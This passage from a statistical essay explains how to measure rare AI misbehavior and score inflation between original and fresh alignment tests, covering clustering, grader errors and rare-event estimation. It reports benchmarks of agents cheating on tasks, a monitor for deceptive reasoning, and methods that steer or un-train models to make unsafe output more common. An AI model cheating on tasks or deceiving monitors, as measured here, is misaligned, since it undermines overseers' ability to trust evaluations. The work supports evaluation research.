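The Claude 2 model card leaves it unclear whether to count prompts or responses. Its four flagged prompts out of 328 give the interval of 0.33% to 3.09% already mentioned, which is sound for prompts. But as Kaur points out, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and users receive responses. The card does not give the number of harmful responses. If each flagged prompt had at least one, the total could be anywhere from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.22% of responses. Dividing the four flagged prompts by 1,640 would give an interval of 0.07% to 0.62%, but this would mix prompts with responses.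 The card also reports that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, which suggests a substantial correlation between runs.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%. At the other end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but does not give the number of variants, so the total number of runs is unclear. It must be more than 125 for at least some models, because five runs in each of 25 scenarios would make every score a multiple of 0.8 points, and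 GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%.

Having only 25 scenarios limits how precisely we can estimate cheating in general, however many times each one is run. Astra's average of 0.8% could come from one scenario in which it cheated 20% of the time and 24 in which it never did. The clustered standard error would then be 0.8 points, as large as the score. The contrast with Gemini 3.8 Flash holds regardless, because that model's standard error would be below 10 points even if it always cheated in some scenarios and never in the rest. The contrast with Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%, is less certain. If Neon cheated in about 8% of runs in every scenario, it would very probably cheat more than Astra on new scenarios too. But if it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the others, its standard error would be 5.5 points, and the difference could be due to which scenarios Gray Swan happened to choose.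 Scores for each scenario would show which case applies.

### Dividing a budget between items and runs

For a fixed number of runs, one run on each of as many items as possible gives the smallest standard error. But items cost money to write and check. Let a new item cost c_item and a run cost c_run. A budget *C* then buys n = C/(c_item + m × c_run) items, and substituting this into the formula for the squared standard error gives

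SE² = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m) × (c_item + m × c_run)/C

Multiplied out, the product has one term that grows with *m*, which is m × c_run × σ_b², and one that shrinks, which is c_item × σ_w²/m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs per item is

m = √[(c_item/c_run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose a scenario costs $50 to write and a run costs $1. With the ρ of 0.495 from the example, the best choice is about seven runs per scenario. A budget of $10,000 then buys:

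| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 0.71 points |
| 7 | 175 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 142 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 66 | 0.87 |

Numbers of runs per scenario close to the optimum work nearly as well, so a rough guess at ρ is good enough. At a ρ of 0.05, the optimum would be about 31 runs per scenario. One run per scenario is best if a program can generate sound scenarios for about the price of a run, or if each run is a long and expensive agent task.

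The same reasoning changes the number of items needed to detect inflation. With one run per item, detecting a rise in the misbehavior rate from 0.5% to 1% took 4,670 unrelated items in each test. With *m* runs per item and the same ρ on both tests, that number is multiplied by [1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m:

| ρ | 1 run per item | 5 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,670 | 1,310 | 890 | 470 |
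| 0.5 | 4,670 | 2,800 | 2,570 | 2,340 |
| 0.9 | 4,670 | 4,300 | 4,250 | 4,200 |

Repeated runs therefore help a lot if the model fails unpredictably on many items, but very little if it fails reliably on a few. They also help when nobody can enlarge the original test, but only up to a limit. At a ρ of 0.5, 500 original items can't provide more evidence than 1,000 items run once, however many times you run them.

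The share of failures that recur in a second run of the original items also estimates ρ, but poorly when failures are rare. If three of five recur, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the recurrence rate runs from 15% to 95%, which covers most of the table above. Pooling failures from several similar tests would narrow the interval, if their failures recur at similar rates.

More runs help more when two models answer the same questions, because part of the variation between items cancels. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, a reduction of 43%. With unrelated items and a ρ of 0.5, ten runs lower it by only 26%.

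When the misbehavior is picking one option in a multiple-choice question, a developer can remove the noise between runs by reading the probability that the model assigns to that option, which is as good as unlimited runs. Other methods estimate very low failure rates on a single prompt. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, just to reduce noise. At zero temperature a model always takes its more likely option, so on two-option questions it would never fail an item that it normally gets wrong 10% of the time and would always fail one that it normally gets wrong 60% of the time. In Miller's example, where failure rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, this triples the variance between items, which no number of runs can reduce.

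### Scenarios that share a template

Different items can also be near-repeats, because developers often write a few templates and fill in different names, files and sums of money. The design effect then applies to the items within a template, with *m* as the number of items per template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 100 prompts give about as much information as 29 independent ones. Detecting the rise from 0.5% to 1% would then take about 15,900 items per test.

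Miller measured this kind of clustering with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the questions give about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. MGSM has 2,500 questions, made from 250 math problems in different languages. Its ratio was 1.88, making them equivalent to about 710 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10, so a shared source does not always matter much.

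With *t* templates, *k* items per template and *m* runs per item, the squared standard error has three parts:

SE² = σ_template²/t + σ_item²/(tk) + σ_run²/(tkm)

Only new templates shrink all three. The developer should therefore compute the clustered standard error from template averages and report the number of both templates and items. Kaur applies the same reasoning to red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each adapted to the model's last response, has completed one trial. A second trial requires starting over with another expert or another random seed.

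A hierarchical model estimates all the levels together. For each run, it sets the log-odds of failure to

ln[p/(1 − p)] = μ + template effect + item effect + δ × (1 if the item is fresh, 0 if it is original)

The model treats the template and item effects as random draws from bell curves whose widths it estimates from the data. The coefficient δ measures the difference between the tests, and its interval accounts for clustering by template and by item. The model pulls the estimate for an item with few runs closer to its template's average, so one lucky or unlucky run has less influence. HiBayES, a software framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits Bayesian models of this type to AI evaluation results.

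These models are hard to fit when failures are rare. Lamberti could not fit the usual logistic version to correctness, because in 82% of the combinations of model, task and format, either every run was correct or none was. When all the runs agree, the best-fitting log-odds are infinite. A simpler linear model did fit, though many of its estimates of the variation between tasks were at an extreme, such as zero. In a misbehavior test with a 1% failure rate, most items will have no failures, and perhaps only two or three templates will have any. A Bayesian prior on the amount of variation makes the model usable in that case, but the prior then largely determines the estimated variation between templates, and so the width of the interval for δ. A developer who uses such a model should repeat the analysis with other priors and publish the number of templates with failures in each test.

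## How do grading errors change the answer?

When failures are rare, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of innocent runs can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If the misbehavior rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the measured rate then rises by only about a third, and detecting the change takes about 13,000 items in each test instead of 4,700. Reading the flagged runs by hand avoids most of this increase. A grader that makes different errors on the original and fresh tests is a more serious problem, because it can create or hide a gap however many items there are.

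### False alarms among rare failures

A grader's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of innocent runs that it flags. If the true misbehavior rate is *p*, then

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 50 of 10,000 runs are failures. The grader catches 45 of the failures and wrongly flags about 100 of the other 9,950 runs. The observed failure rate is 1.4% instead of 0.5%, and 69% of the flagged runs are not failures.

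On a validation set in which half the runs are failures, 99% of this grader's flags would be correct. That share, called precision, depends on how common failures are, so a precision measured on one set of runs doesn't apply to another with a different failure rate. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a monitor that looks for deception in a model's written reasoning. The monitor had 81% precision and 84% sensitivity on an internal dataset, and it flagged 2.1% of the model's responses in conversations representative of real use. If deception was less common in those conversations than in the dataset, probably fewer than 81% of the flags there were correct.

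Agreement with human labels is even less informative. At a true rate of 0.5%, a grader that never flags anything agrees with perfect human labels on 99.5% of runs, while the grader in the example agrees on only 99.0%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that significance tests on raw scores from model graders produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement with humans was "almost perfect".

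*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that grading errors push low rates up and high rates down. For the grader in the example, the two effects cancel at a true rate of 9.1%. Some published rates are far lower. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,100 outputs. A grader that wrongly flagged one innocent output in 2,100 would give the same figure for a model that never violated the policy. By the rule of three, to show that a grader's false-alarm rate is lower than that, it would have to grade about 6,400 innocent outputs without a false alarm.

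### A doubling that looks like a rise of a third

With this grader, true rates of 0.5% and 1% appear as

original test: 0.9 × 0.5% + 1% × 99.5% = 1.445%

fresh test: 0.9 × 1% + 1% × 99% = 1.890%

The observed gap is 0.445 points, and the fresh rate is 1.31 times the original one. Putting the observed rates into the detection formula, for 80% power and a two-sided 5% level, gives

n = 7.85 × (0.01445 × 0.98555 + 0.0189 × 0.9811) / 0.00445² ≈ 13,000

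Most of the increase comes from false alarms, which add noise to both rates. Missed failures cost little:

| False-alarm rate (sensitivity 90%) | Observed rates | Share of original-test flags that are correct | Items per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45% and 0.90% | 100% | 5,190 |
| 0.1% | 0.55% and 1.00% | 82% | 5,970 |
| 1% | 1.45% and 1.89% | 31% | 13,000 |
| 5% | 5.43% and 5.85% | 8% | 46,200 |

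Grading errors also make it harder to rule out inflation. If both true rates are 0.5%, ruling out half a percentage point takes about 8,900 items per test by the simple formula, compared with 2,460 under perfect grading. The developer has to shrink the margin to 0.445 points, because grading errors would reduce a true half-point gap to that size. A margin stated as a ratio is more misleading. If the observed rate doubled from 1.445% to 2.89%, the true rate would have risen from 0.5% to 2.1%, so a developer who rules out a doubling of the observed rate has ruled out only a fourfold increase in misbehavior.

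### Correcting the rates

Solving the first equation for *p* gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

corrected rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

For an observed rate of 1.445%, it gives 0.445/0.89 = 0.5%. In practice, developers have to estimate *s* and *f* from runs that humans have labeled. With *q* for the observed rate on *n* runs, *m₀* labeled innocent runs and *m₁* labeled failures, Lee and colleagues give the squared standard error as

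SE² = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

When failures are rare, *p*² makes the last term tiny, so nearly all the labels should go to innocent runs. But even with 500 labeled innocent runs, the middle term alone contributes a standard error of 0.5 points, which is as large as the rate.

Corrections based on few labels can give impossible rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. It raised false alarms on three of 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2%, and the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. But the Clopper-Pearson interval for three in 94 runs from about 0.7% to 9%, so the cutoff was very uncertain. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one estimate of the grader's false alarms used three labels, and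 three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

If the developer applies the same estimates of *s* and *f* to both tests, the error in *f* almost cancels from the gap. The correction then divides the observed gap by about 0.89, which restores the gap's size but none of the lost power. Using the same estimates also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both tests. Without that assumption, each test needs its own labels. With 500 labeled innocent runs per test, the uncertainty in *f* alone gives the corrected gap a standard error of 0.7 points, larger than the half-point gap. Detecting that gap would take about 7,700 labeled innocent runs per test, even with unlimited graded runs, whereas humans could detect it by grading 4,670 runs per test themselves.

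The same problem affects a developer who only wants to show that a model's misbehavior rate is below 1%. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert such a limit into a limit on the observed rate, then lower it to allow for uncertainty about the grader. In the example, a 1% limit on the true rate becomes a 1.89% limit on the observed rate. If the false-alarm rate is estimated from one mistake in 100 innocent runs, the allowance lowers that limit to about 0.25%, even with 10,000 graded runs. A model that never misbehaved would then fail, because its observed rate would still be around 1%.

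### When the grader errs differently on the two tests

Developers often improve a grader by reading transcripts and correcting its mistakes. If the transcripts come from the original test, the grader may become more accurate there than on new scenarios. Suppose the true misbehavior rate is 0.5% on both tests and the grader's sensitivity is 90%, but its false-alarm rate is 0.5% on the original test and 1% on the fresh one. The observed rates are then 0.95% and 1.45%. With 13,000 items in each test, the developer would find a statistically significant gap about 96% of the time even though there is no inflation, and adding more items would make this false finding more likely.

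Tuning the grader on the original test can also hide inflation. Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures on the original test but only 45% of the less familiar ones on the fresh test, with a 1% false alarm rate on both. True failure rates of 0.5% on the original test and 1% on the fresh test would then both appear as about 1.4%.

A grader can miss new kinds of failure because its instructions have no category for them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's food-ordering agent, whose model grader scored only intent, brand voice and personalization. In 114 cases the grader's notes described a problem with order confirmation or the cart, and in 113 of them it recorded the problem only under "brand voice". The system's pass/fail check ignored those scores and flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers found 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen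 correction therefore could not estimate the true defect rate from the check's results.

False alarms can also look like worse behavior. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content where another OpenAI model scored 0.943. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

Lee and colleagues note that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the labeled runs differ from the test runs, provided the grader's errors depend only on whether a run is truly a failure. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows how large the error can be when that condition fails. On biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another. In raw grades from Mistral Large, the better model scored 12.7 points lower than the other. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models,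 it scored 33 points lower, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

Fiedler recommends checking whether *s* − *f*, known as Youden's J, is the same for both models. When failures are rare, this check can miss grading errors that create a false difference between the tests. A grader with 89.5% sensitivity and 0.5% false alarms on one test, and 90% and 1% on the other, has a J of 0.89 on both, but it creates a gap of half a percentage point between equal true rates. Developers should compare the false-alarm rates directly, but detecting a difference between 0.5% and 1% takes about 4,700 runs labeled as free of misbehavior from each test, as many items as it would take to detect the inflation with perfect grading.

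### How stable are model graders?

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five models records of agents' actions and a written safety policy, and asked them to judge each record safe or unsafe. When they repeated an identical request at temperature zero, the verdicts disagreed in 0.7% of pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. They then reworded the policy in ways that three human annotators agreed preserved its meaning. Moving exceptions to the front flipped up to 9.1% more verdicts than repetition alone, and restructuring sentences flipped 10.4% more for Gemini 3 Flash. Rewording caused no extra flips for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable grader, but its verdicts on repeated identical requests disagreed in 6.3% of pairs.

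These figures are not false-alarm rates, and graders should be steadier on ordinary runs because Weng and colleagues chose many of their cases for being ambiguous. But between 18% and 43% of the flips occurred on clear cases after a rewording that kept the policy's meaning. When the true rate is 0.5%, flips on even 1% of innocent runs would matter. A developer should therefore freeze the grader's model, instructions and settings, then grade both tests again in one batch.

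Taking a majority vote of three grades reduces random errors. If each grade had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the vote would falsely flag about 0.03% of runs without misbehavior. Voting doesn't help when a transcript consistently misleads the grader, and using several different models as graders may not help either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety graders with human labels on models' responses to prompts meant to elicit harmful content. On some kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. Their accuracy also varied with the model under test.

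Grading errors also depend on the subject of the test item. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognizing explicit harms such as violence. A fresh test with more financial scenarios than the original could therefore have a different grading error even with the same grader.

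### Human review and its costs

Reading every transcript is often impractical. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had too many to read by hand, so it used AI reviewers to help look for cheating in its evaluations. A two-stage review, in which the grader screens all runs and people read only those it flags, works well for rare failures. If the people judge the flagged runs correctly, this removes every false alarm, including any difference in false alarms between the tests. In the example, it reduces the requirement from 13,000 items per test to 5,190, and people read only about 173 flagged runs across both tests.

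If the grader misses 10% of failures on both tests, both measured rates are 10% too low, but their ratio is still right. People can check for misses by reading a random sample of unflagged runs, but the sample has to be large. By the rule of three, if 600 unflagged runs contain no failures, missed failures could still make up 0.5% of unflagged runs, as much as the entire true rate. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs from each test. Finding one missed failure among 600 would suggest eight or nine missed failures in a test of 5,190 items, in which the grader catches only about 23.

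Planting failures is an easier way to measure a grader's sensitivity. For *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) edited 16 agent transcripts to violate the grading rules. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11, and three other models caught 14 each. With so few transcripts, the Clopper-Pearson interval for 11 of 16 is wide, from 41% to 89%. Planted failures may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

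Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids assumptions about the grader's errors. People label a random sample of runs from each test, and the grader's results adjust for luck in which runs the sample contains:

estimate = human rate on sample + λ × (grader's rate on all runs − grader's rate on sample)

Suppose people label 500 of 5,000 runs and find three failures, or 0.6%. The grader flags 1.6% of the sample and 1.4% of all runs, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many failures. PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, corrects for this difference using a weight, λ, chosen to minimize the variance of the estimate. For this grader λ is about 0.31, so the estimate is 0.6 + 0.31 × (1.4 − 1.6), or 0.54%. The grader's errors affect both of its rates equally on average, so they cancel even if the grader is much worse on fresh items.

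Even with unlimited graded runs, this protection requires about 2,900 human labels per test to detect the rise from 0.5% to 1%, 37% fewer than with no grader. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that PPI is worthwhile when the squared correlation between the grader's labels and human labels is at least 0.4, and that a grader below 0.2 is too poor to use. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.28 on the original test, and reducing the grader's false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 0.74. Arawjo's software accepts as few as 15 human labels, but at a true failure rate of 0.5%, 93% of samples of 15 contain no failures.

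To blind the grading, the developer removes test names, dates and other identifying details, then mixes the runs from both tests in random order. This takes almost no effort. Even irrelevant details can change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version tags and audit dates to the policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts flipped. Blinding prevents the label "fresh test" from affecting the result, though it can't make unfamiliar scenarios easier to grade.

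Human reviewers need blinding too, including to the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labeling form showed the model's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it. Reviewers who see only flagged runs can infer the verdict, so the developer should mix in the random sample of unflagged runs.

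## Can rare failures be measured with fewer runs?

Yes, but most methods that save runs are too imprecise to compare two tests. They can distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million, but score inflation may be only a twofold difference. A simpler option is to include more risky items in both tests and then reweight the results to correct for the oversampling. In an example below, detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% then takes about 2,170 items per test instead of 4,670.

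### The price of direct counting

The relative error of a counted failure rate is about 1/√(np), so reaching a relative error of *r* takes

n ≈ 1/(p × r²)

runs. For a relative error of 10%, that means 10,000 runs at a failure rate of 1% and 10 million at 0.001%. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use the second case to show why direct counting becomes unaffordable. With far fewer than 1/*p* runs, the count is almost always zero. As Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out, it then cannot distinguish a rate of 1 in 10 billion from one that is 10 billion times lower.

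Whatever the method, detecting a doubling with 80% power requires a relative error of about 18% in each of the two rates, because the logarithm of the ratio, ln 2 or 0.69, has to be 2.80 standard errors. Direct counting achieves this accuracy with about 33 failures per test. If each estimate is only accurate to within a factor of three, a true doubling could show up as anything from a 4.5-fold fall to an 18-fold rise.

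### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling draws runs from a proposal, a version of the model that fails more often, and gives each run a weight to correct for this. If *p(y)* is the probability that the original model produces run *y*, and *q(y)* is the probability that the proposal does, then

weight of run y = p(y)/q(y)

estimated rate = (sum of the weights of the failed runs)/(number of runs)

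Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 runs on some prompt, and the proposal fails in 20% of its runs. In 500 runs, the proposal produces about 100 failures. If all failures have the same weight, that weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. The estimate's relative error is about 9%. Direct counting would need 1.25 million runs to reach the same relative error.

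Real weights vary much more. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

The proposal can also miss a kind of failure. Suppose the model has a second way of failing, also with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which the proposal makes no more likely. The true rate is then 2 in 10,000. About 95% of 500-run batches contain no failure of the second kind and give an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The other 5% usually contain one such failure, with a weight of 1, and give an estimate of 21 in 10,000. The estimates are right on average, but almost every one is either half the true rate or about ten times it. A typical batch shows no sign of this error, because its roughly 100 equally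 weighted failures make the estimate look very precise.

Wu and Hilton applied importance sampling to a model's inputs. They gave random strings of tokens to transformers of one to four layers and asked how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. They checked the true rates with 4.3 billion direct samples, and these lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. With 65,536 model calls, importance sampling beat both direct counting and methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. But importance sampling requires the exact probability of each input, which nobody can calculate for handwritten scenarios. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, add that for the rarest targets the method's search often finds no input that triggers the behavior, so the estimate is zero.

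*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model, which is closer to what an alignment test needs:

1. Compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with unsafe behavior.
2. Add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model generates text, which makes it less safe.
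3. Keep the weights moderate by mixing in the original model's token probabilities, or by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens.
4. Choose the strength, mix and switching point by trying them on a tenth of the prompts.
5. Generate runs on every prompt, grade them and weight the failures.

The estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer runs. But the direct estimates came from 10,000 runs per prompt. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that many runs yield about ten failures and an interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, so agreement on a single prompt could not show that the estimates were accurate to much better than a factor of two.

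Importance sampling did less well in a later test by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), reported in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They ran the method 40 times on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 runs. The estimates averaged 1.7 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000. Direct counting with the same number of runs (14,336) would have been less noisy, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000. On a request about illegal goods that Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully 0.25% of the time, five estimates averaged 0.57%, an error that would be indistinguishable from a real doubling of the rate. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned their own more carefully, but the results show that a 10- to 20-fold reduction in runs is not guaranteed.

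Their alternative, Weighted Ensemble, samples only from the original model. It pauses many half-written responses, copies those that seem likely to fail, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that their total stays the same. The best versions were about twice as efficient as direct counting on the toxic-story task. Weighted Ensemble also stays more accurate when the definition of failure changes, because it is not tailored to one kind of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old runs, importance sampling underestimated the new rate by 58%, while most versions of Weighted Ensemble were within 3%. A fresh test that reveals a new kind of misbehavior would cause the same problem for an importance-sampling proposal built around the old kind.

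The largest efficiency gains come at rates far below those of most alignment tests. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's weights to create the proposal. For some events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, they report an average gain of over 800 times, after accounting for training. With 128 runs per estimate, the 95th-percentile error still averaged a factor of 16.

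None of this removes grading errors, because importance sampling estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's runs, false alarms included.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another approach is to measure failures where they are common and extrapolate to where they are rare. Logit-path extrapolation, from May 2026, blends a model's token probabilities with those of a less safe variant. The developer measures the failure rate at several blends and plots its logarithm against the blending proportion. The developer then fits a straight line to the part of the plot that looks straight and extends the line to estimate the original model's failure rate.

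Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one graded batch. Their main example is a version of Qwen3-8B that developers trained to compare secret tokens in constant time. It fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak the secret. The method has three steps:

1. *Amplify.* Let *M* be the model before safety training and *N* the model after it. For each possible next token, ALE computes log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) and rescales the results into probabilities. Setting α to −1 gives *N* and 0 gives *M*, while positive values undo the training and keep going in the same direction.
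2. *Locate.* ALE generates ungraded runs at many values of α and measures how far the token probabilities have moved from those of *M*. This indicates where failures should be common but the curve has not yet flattened out.
3. *Estimate.* At the chosen value α\*, a grader labels 1,024 new runs. The share of failures gives the rate P\* there. The token probabilities of each failed run show how quickly that run becomes more likely as α rises, and the average over the failures is the slope *s* of the logarithm of the failure rate.

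The rate at any other value β is then

P(β) = P\* × e^((β − α\*) × s)

In the example, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at an α of 4.5. Suppose the slope is 1.5. Extrapolating from 4.5 back to −1, a distance of 5.5, gives an estimated rate of 0.121 × e^(−8.25), or about 1 in 32,000. If the slope is off by 10%, the estimate changes by a factor of 2.3. The curve may also bend between 4.5 and −1, and a batch at α\* cannot rule that out.

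Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimated rates by direct counting, and 37 were within a factor of three of the counted rate. Each case in the short-code suite took about 2,600 ungraded runs in addition to the graded ones. With equal numbers of graded runs, ALE had a median error of a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted through four blends.

That is impressive for rates as low as a few in 100,000, but not enough to detect a doubling reliably. On short pieces of code, the ratio of ALE's estimate to the direct count typically varied by a factor of 1.78. If the errors on an original and a fresh test were independent and this large, comparing the two would detect a doubling about 13% of the time. For importance sampling with a carefully chosen proposal, the factor was 1.32, which would raise the chance of detection to 42%. Both percentages are somewhat too low, because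 part of the variation came from the direct counts, some of which were based on as few as five failures.

Errors were larger for longer programs. One ALE estimate was five times too high and another eight times too low. When Reichherzer and colleagues instead reweighted the same batches by importance sampling, one estimate was 77 times too low and another 11 times too high. In the second case, the trained model's remaining failures were programs that loaded a file safely but did not catch the resulting error. Amplification mostly produced programs that loaded the file unsafely, so samples from the proposal distribution rarely included the remaining kind of failure.

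This weakness is a particular problem when measuring score inflation. The method gets its direction from the safety training, and inflation means that the training worked better on the original items than on fresh ones. Undoing the training may therefore make failures much more common on the original items while barely changing them on the fresh ones. The slopes and extrapolation errors would then differ between the two tests, so the errors would not cancel in the comparison.

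### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small sample of queries to a much larger set. They estimate each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that it triggers the behavior, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores fall near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it. From a sample of 900 queries, for example, they can predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of such forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

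A developer can use a forecast like this to learn that some query will eventually make the model fail, but it is less informative about the average failure rate, which is what a fresh test measures. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment, and their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Tail estimates can also look convincing when they are mostly noise. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared an ordinary version of Qwen2.5-3B with one whose inputs contained random noise. Zhou estimated the tail index for each version, which describes how slowly the most toxic scores thin out. With 2,000 prompts per version, the indices differed by 0.28, nearly three times the smallest difference Zhou would have reported. With 30,000 prompts per version, they differed by 0.009. All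 the small samples had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, so passing the test did not mean the estimate was reliable.

Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 31,400 prompts per model. Jones and colleagues need less data because they assume the shape of the tail instead of estimating it, so this number does not apply directly to their forecasts. But they acknowledge that a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries were sampled. A developer who fits one line to an original test and another to a fresh one could easily mistake this sampling variation for score inflation.

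### One prompt at a time

Except for those on Wu and Hilton's method and the forecasts over queries, the experiments above estimated failure rates on fixed prompts. Like repeated runs, the methods they tested don't reduce the variation between items. So if runs of the same item have a correlation of 0.5, a developer would still need 2,340 items per test.

Failure rates can differ enormously between test items, even when one is a rewording of the other. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimated that the model Phi-4 had a 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For one of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 0.15%. Knowing the precise rate for either prompt would be little help in estimating the rate for the other.

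Estimating each item separately is also a poor use of runs. At 500 runs per item, 2,340 items take 1.17 million runs per test, while direct counting takes 4,670. Importance sampling is more efficient with one run, or a few, on each of many items, and the weighted results averaged. Each estimate is right on average, so the errors tend to cancel as long as no single weight dominates. The errors of an extrapolated trend may all go in the same direction, and then averaging does not help.

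Most of these methods also need access to the model's weights or token probabilities, which developers have for their own models but outside testers often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts and responses. Its method turns random numbers into prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, generates variations of them, and repeats. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the overall probability. As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate how often models produced excessively long answers. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the results do not estimate how common a behavior is in real use. A test made of realistic scenarios would have the same limitation.

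### Putting more risky items in both tests

A developer can also make failures more common by choosing different items, which requires no access to the model's internals. Suppose 10% of the scenarios in a pool are of a risky kind, such as those in which the model can hide a mistake, and the rest are ordinary. The developer fills 40% of each test with risky items:

| Kind of item | Share of pool | Share of each test | Failure rate, original | Failure rate, fresh |
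|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10% | 40% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
| Ordinary | 90% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The overall rate weights each kind by its share of the pool, *W*, not by its share of the test:

overall rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

SE² = W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

This gives failure rates of 0.5% on the original test and 1% on the fresh one, as in the main example. Detecting the difference takes about 2,170 items per test instead of 4,670. The best share of items for each kind is proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), which makes about 40% of the items risky in this example.

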